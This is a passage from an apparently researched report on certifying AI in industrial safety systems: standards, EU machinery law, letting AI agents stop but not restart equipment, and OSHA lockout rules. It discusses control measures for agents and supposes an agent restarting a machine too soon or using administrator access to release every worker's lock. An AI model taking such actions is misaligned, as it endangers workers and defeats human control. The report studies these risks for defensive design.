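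For the mixer's camera, the first stage would include checking that the training images show people kneeling, carrying drums and wearing dark overalls in poor light. A model trained on thousands of images of upright workers and only a handful of people lying on the floor may learn to overlook people on the floor, who most need it to work. In the second stage, an assessor would look at how the developers trained the model and whether it still performs well on new images. The third stage concerns the running system, including how fast it sends the stop signal and what it does when steam covers the lens. It is harder to determine how many tests would justify a given SIL, which depends more on statistics than on the structure of the assessment.

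A developer cannot be certified as compliant with TR 5469 in the usual sense, because a technical report describes methods and imposes no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. The German standards institute DIN lists Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project begun in February 2025. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, but gives specific detail only on machine learning.

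Assessors can already certify learned components, as Invanta's announcement shows, but the specification meant to make their judgements comparable is incomplete. Two assessors could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same detector belongs to class II or class III.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

EU law will soon require outside assessment for some of these components. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), includes software in its definition of a safety component. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

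Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but the regulation requires a notified body to approve safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Legislators made this rule because such components depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other systems. If the mixer's manufacturer builds a self-evolving safety system into the machine, the notified body assesses only that system. Buying in a component that has already passed does not trigger a new assessment of the mixer.

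The regulation does not cover high-voltage switchgear, and it leaves low-voltage switchgear to a separate directive. It therefore does not apply to the breakers in a substation or the breaker in the mixer's electrical room.

Annex III lists the health and safety requirements for machines, several of which concern operations a plant might let an AI system perform.

| Operation | What Annex III requires |
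|---|---|
| Trip | The stop control has priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command |
| Reset | Releasing an emergency stop only permits a restart |
| Restart | Someone must deliberately operate a control, except that a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this creates no hazard |
| Bypass | If a machine has to run with a protective device disabled, its hazardous functions may work only in reduced-risk conditions and while someone keeps operating a control, unless other measures make the area safe |
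| Change a limit | Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning |

An AI system that raised the mixer's trip pressure to a dangerous value would plainly break these rules. But the regulation does not reserve restarting for people, so an AI system might be allowed to restart the mixer in automatic mode if the manufacturer could show that nobody would be in danger.

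Annex III adds requirements for control systems that have self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The machine must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year so that a national authority can check its compliance. For safety software of any kind, a log of the versions installed after the sale must be kept for five years.

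### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The maker of a detector like the mixer's camera would normally train the model, freeze it so it stops learning, and ship the same file to every customer. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term describes the behaviour of such a model.

The testing company Intertek argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that whether a system counts as self-evolving depends on its inherent ability to adapt. A pre-trained model that adapts its behaviour during operation may therefore qualify, even though it has stopped learning. Intertek (2025) concedes that this broader reading may make compliance harder for companies, but Intertek also sells certification and so would benefit from it.

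The text of the regulation offers some support to both sides. A frozen network is still opaque and dependent on its data, two of the reasons legislators gave for outside assessment. They exempted software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first half of that description but arguably not the second, since nobody programmed its response to each image.

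On the other hand, if every trained model were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing to the words "machine learning approaches" that follow it. The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess the risks of an intended evolution in a machine's behaviour over its lifetime, and a frozen model has no such evolution.

TR 5469 gives a practical reason to prefer the broader reading. At every level where a model could affect a safety function, the report excludes models that keep learning. If only those models counted as self-evolving, compulsory assessment would apply almost entirely to products that safety engineers already advise against, and would miss the frozen detectors that companies can sell. TR 5469 appeared after the regulation, so it is not evidence of what the legislators meant.

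For now, the dispute may make less difference than it seems to. Even if the mixer's camera is not self-evolving, it is a protective device that detects people, and the regulation puts such devices in a second list of sensitive products. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), manufacturers of certain products may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards, which are European standards the EU has officially recognised as a way to meet the law, and those standards cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, a manufacturer would find it hard to avoid a notified body, whichever reading is correct.

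### How the 2026 reform moved machinery out of the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation was supposed to work alongside the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which places extra obligations on "high-risk" systems in areas such as data governance, cybersecurity and quality management. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that. AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply to it directly.

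Instead, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU recognises AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), they imagine a forklift whose AI should detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes by hand just in time. Afterwards, no record shows whether the fault lay in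 the sensors, the training data or the AI system.

They object because they fear the delegated act may provide weaker safeguards than the AI Act. They also argue that technical standards cannot fill the gap in the meantime, because a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. They warn that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The Omnibus has already tied one half of the definition to the provider's intended purpose, although a brake that exists to prevent collisions still meets it.

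The complaint about timing is weaker than it first appears, because workers face a delay whichever law covers the forklift. All of the AI Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the European Union also postponed those for high-risk AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, the same date by which the machinery requirements must apply. The move does add the risk that the Commission will be late or will leave something out.

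The complaint about records is stronger. From January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will require some machines to record safety-related decisions, but only so that national authorities can check compliance. It gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see the data. The duty also applies only to self-evolving control systems. If the forklift's model is frozen and the narrow reading prevails, the manufacturer may not have to record the decision.

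The argument for the move is that it avoids double certification. Ståhl and Romani attribute the move to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, which wanted simpler compliance. EUROGIP, which is not an industry lobby, explains that the old arrangement could have meant one assessment under the AI Act for the AI component and another under the Machinery Regulation for the complete machine. Under the new arrangement, a manufacturer should in principle need only the second. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

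Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The European Commission made the same point in its draft guidelines two months before the change, noting that manufacturers could include the AI checks in their existing risk and quality procedures. The saving may therefore be smaller than the phrase "double certification" suggests.

The reform also doesn't end the overlap for a machine like the mixer. The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules but left pressure equipment under them. A camera that stops the blades would fall under the Machinery Regulation, while a model that predicts runaway pressure and shuts the feed valve could fall under the AI Act. The Commission's draft includes a vision system in a robot cell and a predictor of runaway pressure among its examples of AI safety components.

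### How far certification reaches an AI agent

Nearly all of the case for certification fits a detector better than an agent. An assessor can test both of the camera's outputs, but has no comparable list of outputs to test for an agent that works out its own actions. Under TR 5469, an agent built on a large language model would probably be class III today, because nobody has established which properties it would need or how to test for them.

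That rating also affects agents that never touch a safety function. An agent that sets the mixer's feed rate is at level C because its mistakes change how often the pressure trip has to act. TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods for class III technology at that level either. A cautious reader would put such an agent at level D, behind barriers that keep its mistakes from affecting the trip. A more permissive reader could answer that the trip can be built to withstand a faulty controller, as it already must withstand a careless operator. This works only if the engineers designed the trip to act as often as the agent's mistakes require.

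TR 5469 discusses adding a technical or human supervisor to approve an AI system's decisions. It warns that a technical supervisor may not be feasible when the decisions are very complex, which is when a plant would most want an agent. A human supervisor can make things worse. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously.

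Under the EU's AI Act, a component can count as a safety component either because its provider intends it to reduce risk or because its failure would endanger people or property. A vendor who sells an agent to optimise production avoids the first criterion but will find the second harder to avoid. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide, whatever the vendor calls it. The Commission's draft also counts AI that could prevent a protective response, which would include an agent with permission to bypass the mixer's trip.

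However, an agent that is a safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to needs outside assessment, or if the product's maker may assess it alone only by following harmonised standards. The Machinery Regulation's lists of such products include saws, presses and vehicle lifts, but not industrial mixers. An agent that controls only the mixer's feed could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules for machinery, although it might come under those for pressure equipment if the vessel needs outside assessment. The law firm Osborne Clarke considers the Commission's interpretation of this test expansive, so the final guidelines could be narrower.

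A plant might also connect an agent to a mixer it already owns. The European Union treats some digital changes to a machine as substantial modifications, and whoever makes one has to carry out a new conformity assessment. A change qualifies if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective devices that alter the safety control system. A plant that gave an agent a login to the mixer's controls and decided that no new protection was necessary might therefore never have to carry out the assessment.

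The legislators anticipated agents. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess, and one covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The list has no product code for machinery, which now falls under its own regulation. Such a code determines who may assess an agent, but it doesn't provide a method for the assessment.

An agent becomes easier to certify as its permissions shrink. Suppose the only safety action the mixer's agent can take is to send a stop request to a conventional safety controller, which also receives signals from the guard switch and pressure transmitter. An assessor could then certify the controller and verify that nothing the agent sends can cancel a stop from another source. The agent's judgement would remain uncertified, and the plant could claim no risk reduction for it. The agent could err only by missing a necessary stop,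 which the other devices would still have to catch, or by requesting an unnecessary one.

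## The case for letting AI stop equipment but not restart it

An AI agent has a one-way permission if it can request a stop but do nothing else to a safety system. It may add stops to those the conventional system makes, but it may not reset, restart or bypass anything, or veto a stop that a person or another device has started.

Letting an AI agent stop equipment but not restart it is attractive because it requires little trust in the agent. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes designs in which the equipment stays safe whatever the AI outputs. A stop request fits that description if the mixer is safe both at standstill and while running under its ordinary protection. NCC Group adds that this alone cannot justify using AI, because a random number generator with the same limits would be just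 as safe. Supporters of the one-way permission must also show that the AI catches enough real hazards to justify its false stops.

### Who supports a one-way permission

The rule that AI may stop equipment but not restart it is mostly implicit in practice. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners does not contain it, since their warning covers all safety decisions. The closest published version is probably in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey with criteria for judging whether robot models are ready for industry. Under these criteria, a system may refuse or suspend a command when the risk is unacceptable, but only authorised operators may control safety overrides. The criteria also let the system modify a command, which a stop-only rule would not allow.

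Some research laboratories have adopted the part of the rule that forbids bypassing interlocks. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an LLM-based agent that runs a coating machine. Its commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operator's panel, so an interlock that blocks a person also blocks the agent. The developers have not tested this arrangement against deliberate attempts to defeat it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller" and keeping the instrument's own interlocks. Both papers concern what an agent must not bypass, so they are weaker evidence that it should have its own protective stop.

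Designers differ more over resets. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN that may propose resetting a group of circuit boards. An operator must confirm the command, and software blocks it if the equipment is in an unsuitable state. *From Detection to Action* (2026) gives agents a larger role by having them plan how to return a plant from a faulty state to operation and work out the control actions needed. Other software remains responsible for validating safety. If those actions included clearing a trip, the design would break the one-way rule.

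One laboratory has reversed the rule for an experiment that holds ions in a trap. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), an agent writes programs for the experiment, but a person must approve switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, because doing so loses every ion and forces a full reload. Letting AI stop equipment but not restart it assumes that people can restart the equipment without much loss or effort, and that stopping it injures nobody.

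### Rules that already separate stopping from restarting

Workplace rules often let many more people stop work than resume it. U.S. federal rules for offshore oil and gas give all personnel the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work may resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility determines that the danger is gone, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

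OSHA (2012) has similar rules for cranes. Anyone who notices a safety problem must signal a stop, and the crane operator must obey the signal "irrespective of who gives it". An operator with a safety concern may refuse to handle loads until a qualified person has determined that it is safe to continue.

The permissions differ because stopping and restarting require different knowledge. One sign of danger is enough to justify a stop, but a safe restart requires knowing that no danger remains, including any the instruments don't measure, such as a fitter inside the vessel.

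Machines follow the same pattern. ISO 13850 requires a person to reset an emergency stop, and Leuze adds that nobody may start the machine until someone has released and acknowledged every stop device assigned to it. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* advises that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. Interlocks, however, normally reset themselves, as the mixer's guard interlock does when someone closes the guard.

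An AI stop needs to stay latched until a person clears it, as a trip does. Suppose a camera stops the mixer when it sees a worker near the shaft, and the stop clears as soon as the camera no longer sees anyone. If the worker crouches behind a drum, the stop will clear while the worker is still near the shaft. The AI will in effect have reset the mixer, which the one-way rule doesn't allow.

Designers also have to decide what should happen when the AI stops responding. OSHA requires a crane operator who loses contact with the signaller to safely stop any work that depends on signals. A plant could likewise trip the mixer whenever the AI stops responding, but then it would lose a batch with every software crash. If the plant did nothing, the AI could be down for weeks before anyone noticed. An alarm would alert staff to the failure without stopping the mixer.

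Stop-work authority is an imperfect model for AI. The offshore rule protects workers from reprisal because they may hesitate to halt production if they fear losing their jobs. That concern doesn't apply to software, and a badly tuned program could stop a plant far more often than a nervous worker would.

Some rules give workers less power to stop equipment than the offshore rule does. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how the law allocates the power to halt dangerous technology, describes a California refinery rule adopted after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Applied to AI, that rule would let an agent recommend a shutdown but not trigger one. Law written for AI offers little guidance on restarting. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez examined, only seven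 had binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none of those seven fully explained when operation may resume.

### How a second channel reduces missed hazards

The engineering argument for letting AI stop equipment but not restart it is redundancy. If either the interlock or the AI can trip the mixer, the mixer keeps running during a hazard only when both miss it. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting.

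Suppose the pressure interlock fails 1 in 100 times that it needs to act, and the AI fails 1 in 5. If their failures are independent, both will fail in 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 of cases, or 1 in 500, so adding even an AI this unreliable would cut failures by a factor of five.

Giving the same AI a veto would make the mixer much less safe, even though the AI's accuracy would not change. The mixer would trip only when the interlock and the AI both detected the hazard, which would happen in 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 of demands. The pair would miss 208 demands in 1,000, about 21 times as many as the interlock alone.

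Now suppose that a tenth of the interlock's failures come from a pressure sensor that the AI also reads. The AI cannot catch those failures, so in 0.001 of demands neither the interlock nor the AI stops the equipment. The AI also misses a fifth of the remaining 0.009, which adds 0.0018. The total is 0.0028, or 2.8 in 1,000 demands.

| Demands the AI misses | Both miss, per 1,000 demands, if failures are independent | Both miss, per 1,000 demands, if a tenth of interlock failures are shared |
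|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| None | 0 | 1 |

Even a perfect AI leaves 1 demand in 1,000 unanswered unless it has its own sensor.

An AI that misses 1 demand in 5 falls short of SIL 1, so the plant could not count it as a safety instrumented system. It might belong to a weaker class of protection covered by a separate American standard. Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* explains that plants had long relied on protections of this kind without consistent rules for testing, bypassing or changing them. Classifying the AI stop this way would at least give the plant a reason to test it and track when it is disabled.

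### The cost in false stops

An AI that monitors the mixer continuously has many chances to be wrong. At one judgement a minute, it makes 525,600 a year. If it wrongly reports a hazard once in 100,000 judgements, it will cause about 5.3 false stops a year on average. If a real hazard requires a stop once in ten years, that is about 53 false stops for each necessary one.

Even with an error rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly every time this AI stopped the mixer, nothing would be wrong. To cause only one false stop for each real demand, it could err no more than once in about 5.3 million judgements. CISA and its partners advise plants to make this comparison between an AI system's false positives and the base rate of true ones.

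The calculation assumes that each wrong judgement causes a separate stop. But errors may cluster, because readings taken a minute apart are usually similar. The mixer might then have fewer false stops, but some would recur as soon as an operator restarted it. Someone must therefore be able to disconnect the AI's channel, and under the one-way rule that must be a person.

Few plants would accept so many false stops for the protection the AI adds. If pressure rises enough to require the interlock once in ten years, and the interlock works alone, a rise goes unanswered once in 1,000 years. Adding the AI, with the partly shared sensor, reduces that to about once in 3,600 years. The AI would prevent 0.00072 such events a year and cause 5.3 false stops a year, which is about 7,300 false stops for each event prevented.

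The figures are much better for a hazard that the interlock cannot detect. Suppose the mixer's shaft injures someone once in 50 years, and an AI with a camera would prevent four in five of those injuries. At the same rate of false stops, the plant would have about 330 false stops for each injury prevented. That may still be too many, but the improvement suggests that an AI that can stop equipment but not restart it is most useful where the plant has no other automatic protection.

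### How people and attackers might respond

People may respond to frequent false stops by disabling the AI. A manager who loses five batches a year to it has a motive to switch it off. NCC Group warns that operators may also start to ignore genuine alarms from an AI sensor that gives many false positives. Even the fear of false stops can weaken a safety device. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

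Switching the AI off would return the mixer to its original level of protection if nobody had come to depend on the AI, but operators may have. The joint guidance warns that operators who rely on AI can miss safety information when the AI does, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment without the AI.

Modest complacency would be enough to cancel the benefit. In the shared-sensor example, the AI reduces unanswered demands by a factor of about 3.6. If operators watched the pressure less closely, and it reached the trip point every 2.8 years instead of every ten, accidents would be as frequent as before the plant had the AI. If the plant then disconnected the AI and the operators kept their new habits, the mixer would have an unanswered pressure rise about once in 280 years, compared with once in 1,000 years originally.

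An attacker who took over an agent with a one-way permission could not disable the pressure trip or restart the mixer, but could halt the plant at will. The restriction is still valuable because an agent that can send only a stop request gives an attacker no way to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to do that, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

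For most factories, an unwanted halt is better than a safety trip that someone has secretly disabled. Halts are a greater concern for a water or power supplier, because its customers may suffer. An attacker could also cause repeated false stops until the operators bypassed the AI, removing any protection it had added.

### Making false stops rarer or less costly

Several AI models could vote on whether to stop. IBM notes that redundant sensors in safety systems reduce both false alarms and undetected failures. Suppose three models watch the mixer, each with the error rates used above, and two must agree to stop it. If their errors are independent, the group misses about 1 demand in 10 instead of 1 in 5, and false stops almost disappear. But if all three models share a tenth of their false judgements, the plant will still have a false stop about every two years, and similar models could easily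 share more. The interlock must also stay outside the vote, since two mistaken models could otherwise outvote it.

Another remedy is to sound an alarm first and stop the mixer only if nobody cancels the alarm. Suppose the operator has one minute to respond, and cancels nine in ten false alarms and one in ten real ones. With a single AI, false stops would fall to about one every two years, while unanswered demands would rise only from 2.8 to about 3.5 in 1,000. These assumptions are generous, because an operator who has seen dozens of false alarms since the last real one may cancel the next without looking. A minute is also far too long to wait when someone is caught in the shaft.

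Some passenger trains use an alarm-first design. Perez explains that pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but pulling it between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This avoids stranding people in a tunnel, but passengers may not know whether anyone has received the alarm. When smoke filled a carriage at London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen climbed out onto the track. A mixer with a delayed stop should likewise show nearby workers that someone has received the alarm, and those workers should still have the red button.

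A plant could also cap the number of stops, for example by allowing the AI one a month, after which it could only raise alarms until the next month. This would limit both lost production and what an attacker could do. But at 5.3 false stops a year, the AI would be unable to stop equipment about a fifth of the time, having used its allowance. An attacker could also use up the allowance deliberately.

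A reduced mode may be the most useful remedy, because each false alarm would then cause less disruption. The AI could request a lower feed rate and leave the blades turning. The safety consultancy Kenexis similarly says of conventional protection that not every detected fault requires a shutdown. It gives the example of a reactor where isolating the oxygen is better than shutting down the whole unit.

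The AI doesn't need to choose the reduced mode itself. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) tested AI models that adjusted a chemical process to keep it from tripping, and found that they avoided trips no better than generic alarm-response rules. It recommends handing control to a person, or to fixed logic that puts the plant in a safe holding condition, when the process departs from the model's predictions. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes a similar arrangement, in which a supervisor can switch from the AI to a simple backup that does little more than reach the safe state.

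Fixed logic could do the same on the mixer. The AI would report a problem, and a conventional controller would cut the feed to a rate engineers had approved in advance. Raising the feed again would count as a restart, so a person would make that decision.

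## Who may lock out, tag and re-energise equipment during maintenance

Under a one-way permission, an AI agent can stop the mixer but a person has to restart it. For maintenance work, U.S. law usually also specifies which person. When a fitter climbs into the vessel to replace a blade, normally nobody may restore the power until that fitter has removed the padlock. Of all the mixer's safety controls, this lock is the one with the strongest case for allowing only people to operate it.

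The requirement comes from OSHA's 1989 standard *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147). It covers servicing work during which a machine could injure someone by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy. It excludes construction, agriculture, oil and gas drilling, and electric utilities' installations for generating and delivering power.

### What the rule requires, step by step

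Only "authorized employees", whom the rule defines as people who lock out a machine to service it, may lock out a machine. A supervisor who isn't working on a mixer therefore cannot lock it out for the fitter who is, and neither can software. The rule doesn't specify who may perform some of the other steps.

| Step | On the mixer | Whom the rule names |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Learn what energy the mixer holds and how to control it | The authorized employee |
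| Shut down | Stop the blades and the feed in an orderly way | An employee who operates or services the mixer |
| Isolate | Open the disconnect switch and close the feed valve | No one in particular |
| Lock | Padlock the switch and the valve | The authorized employee |
| Release stored energy | Vent the vessel and support any raised load | No one in particular |
| Verify | Confirm that the mixer is isolated, for example by trying to start it | The authorized employee |
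| Remove the lock | Take off the padlock once everyone is clear | The employee who applied it |

Each lock must show who applied it and be strong enough that forcing it off would take a tool such as bolt cutters. Crew members can put their personal locks on a shared lockbox. If pressure could build up again in the vessel, someone must keep checking the isolation until the work is done.

The rule has one narrow exception, for a worker who has left with the lock still in place. The employer may then direct someone else to remove it, but only under a written procedure on which it has trained its staff. The employer must verify that the worker is not at the facility, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know the lock is gone before they resume work there. Otherwise, a fitter who returns the next morning may assume that the mixer is still locked out.

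### Why a software command does not count as isolation

Under the rule, push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not count as energy-isolating devices. They only signal other equipment to cut the power, and that equipment can fail, for instance if its contacts weld together.

OSHA (2008) applied this exclusion to software in a letter to the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. The company had asked about a programmable logic controller (an industrial computer that runs machinery) that cut power through two contactors (electrically operated switches) wired in series. OSHA replied that the controller was not an energy-isolating device and that it presumed such protection ineffective. Its reasons included component failures, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges and poor maintenance.

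Meeting industry standards is not enough for a remote lockout system to count as isolation. Rockwell Automation asked OSHA about ElectroGuard, which lets a worker lock out equipment from a remote station, and argued that it met three recognised standards. OSHA (2007) still refused to treat it as isolation because it worked through control circuits.

For the same reason, a command from an AI agent cannot replace a lock. Even an agent that never made a mistake would act through controllers and contactors, which can fail after it has given the right command. An agent might still carry out part of the isolation. If the mixer had a motor-driven disconnect switch, the agent could open it and the fitter could then padlock it open, so that no later command could close it. The rule's examples of isolating devices are mostly manual, so the employer would need to confirm that a motor-driven switch qualified.

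Software could do more in minor servicing during normal production, such as small adjustments and tool changes, because the rule exempts these tasks if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. OSHA told both companies that their systems might qualify, but that they would need a hazard analysis of the particular equipment. An employer relying on an AI agent would have to make the same case. Replacing a blade inside the vessel would not count as minor servicing.

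### Two plants that kept the personal lock without the disconnect

OSHA can grant a variance, which is permission to use a different method that protects workers equally well. Two variances help show which parts of lockout the agency considers essential.

OSHA's *Nucor Steel Connecticut Incorporated; Grant of a Permanent Variance* (2016) let a steel mill use a "trapped key" instead of workers' locks on its disconnect switches. The workers, who ground rust off the mill's rolls by hand, could not lock or check the switches themselves. Only qualified electricians could enter the switch room because of the danger of arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge. Removing the trapped key caused safety-rated relays to keep the rolls from moving. The workers secured the key through two lockboxes, and each put a personal lock on the second box. OSHA's lockout rule does not accept control circuitry,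 such as these relays, as a means of isolating equipment, but nobody could restart the rolls until every worker had removed their lock.

The permission covered only this task at this plant, and it ended in 2023. OSHA's *Nucor Steel Connecticut Incorporated; Revocation of Permanent Variance* (2023) records that the company had stopped doing the work and asked the agency to withdraw the permission.

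The second variance concerned a laser that trims car parts inside a closed cell. Workers cleaned the cell for about 15 minutes at the end of each shift, but the laser took between 30 minutes and several hours to restart after a full shutdown. In *Gestamp West Virginia* (2021), OSHA accepted door interlocks that disable the laser and the turntable while a door is open. Each cleaner puts a personal lock on a latch that keeps the door from closing, and carries the key inside. Before anyone enters, the crew presses the start button to check that the turntable stays still. The crew's leader comes out last, after checking that everyone else has left.

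OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019) says the agency judged the steel mill's system by asking whether workers had as much personal control over restoring power as they would under the rule, whether the employer could account for everyone exposed, and whether the workers could verify the isolation. The agency was willing to give up the mechanical disconnect, but in both cases it kept the personal locks. This suggests that it requires people to hold the locks not only because the hardware is mechanical.

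### What came of OSHA's 2019 request

In the 2019 document, OSHA requested information on whether it should accept control-circuit devices more widely. It thought that improvements in the technology since 1989 might justify changing the rule. It believed that employers typically used such devices for tasks like machine set-up, which do not require extensive disassembly or entry into hazardous places that are hard to escape quickly. A fitter inside the mixer's vessel would be in such a place. OSHA also asked about robots, because newer ones move around more freely and may work beside people.

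No new rule has followed so far. In June 2023 the government moved the project to its list of long-term actions, with a target of August 2024 for a proposal, according to Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now “long-term” action in latest regulatory agenda*. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* gives a later target of November 2025. The July 2026 agenda moved the date to November 2026 (Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*). There was no sign of a published proposal by early December.

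The 2026 agenda classifies the project as deregulatory. According to the entry reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, OSHA believes the current rule "significantly and unjustifiably impedes technological innovation" and that computer-based controls may improve safety. The entry does not mention AI.

Employers have some reason to want a general rule, because variances are slow. The steel mill waited about a year and a half for its variance, and the laser plant about two years and seven months. The law firm Keller and Heckman cited the steel mill's case as evidence that the variance process would be unworkable for employers who wanted to rely on control circuits.

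If OSHA accepts computer-based controls, the definition of an energy-isolating device will no longer be enough to bar an AI agent from performing lockout. The case for a human-controlled lock will then depend on the principle behind the variances, that the person exposed to the hazard holds the key.

### Does the key have to belong to a person?

The fitter knows directly whether he or she is still in the vessel, which is the most important fact. An agent would have to infer it from badges, cameras or door counters. Once the padlock is on, mistakes with it also tend to be safe, because a fitter who forgets to remove it or loses the key leaves the mixer off. The lock also gives the fitter a veto over people who want production to resume. An agent that works for the plant and has a target for restarting the mixer would not be injured if it restarted the mixer too soon.

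The exception for absent workers weakens the argument a little, because it shows that somebody else can safely end a lockout after confirming that the worker has gone. An agent with good sensors might one day confirm this better than a shift supervisor. People also neglect lockout, and some are injured as a result. The lockout rule was the fourth most frequently cited OSHA standard in fiscal year 2025, according to Safety+Health.

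An AI agent that protected workers as reliably as personal padlocks do would be more useful alongside the locks than in place of them. Suppose a plant carries out 2,000 lockouts a year, and in 1 of every 100, or 20 a year, someone is still inside the machine when the others think the job is finished. If personal locks fail in 1 of 200 such cases, usually because someone never fitted one, the plant will restore power to an occupied machine about once every ten years. An agent that decides alone and overlooks people equally often would do no better. If the plant restores power only when every lock has been removed and the agent agrees, and the two safeguards fail independently, the interval rises to about 2,000 years.

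The two protections would not fail entirely independently. A fitter who skips the lock because the job will take only a minute may also leave their badge on the workbench. Using both would still be safer than using either alone, unless workers stopped fitting locks because they trusted the agent to notice that they were there.

If a robot enters the vessel instead of the fitter and no person can be hurt by the blades or the feed, nobody needs a personal lock, because the rule applies only where employees could be injured. The owner may still want a lock to protect the robot. The requirement would apply to less maintenance work if machines took over the dangerous parts.

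A plant could also fit an electronic lock that opens only with the fitter's own credential, with an agent passing the request along. This would preserve the principle as long as nobody else could open the lock. But electronic locks usually have an administrator, and an agent with the administrator's account could release every lock in the plant. Bolt cutters leave a broken padlock, whereas an electronic override may leave nothing that the fitter could see from inside the vessel.

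### What an agent could do without the key

The rule requires written procedures for isolating machines but does not forbid software from drafting them. An agent could list the mixer's energy sources, compare the list with the plant's drawings and warn if a planned isolation leaves out a valve. This could prevent a common mistake, in which people carefully lock the wrong device or miss one of several.

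However, the agent's plan would be only as accurate as the drawings. If contractors had added a nitrogen line to the vessel and nobody had recorded it, the agent would leave it out. The fitter's attempt to start the motor would not reveal the error, because nitrogen could still flow in and displace the air even with the motor dead. Someone therefore has to walk along the pipes and look for unrecorded lines. The fitter must also understand the mixer's energy sources before the shutdown, so handing over a finished plan would not by itself satisfy the rule.

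An agent could also block a start command if a lock was still on the board, a work permit was open or a camera showed someone near the shaft. This would apply the one-way permission to maintenance. The agent could keep the mixer off, but its agreement would not be enough to restore power, since the fitter would still have to remove the lock. The plant would need a way for a person to overrule a mistaken refusal, and that override should not bypass the padlocks.

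When a worker appears to have gone home without removing their lock, an agent could search the gate records and telephone them. But the rule makes the employer responsible for verifying that the worker has left, and a gate record may miss someone who came back through another door. Allowing an agent to treat an unanswered call as proof of absence would let the narrow exception for absent workers be used to bypass the lock.

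### Remote switching, reclosing and clearances for line crews

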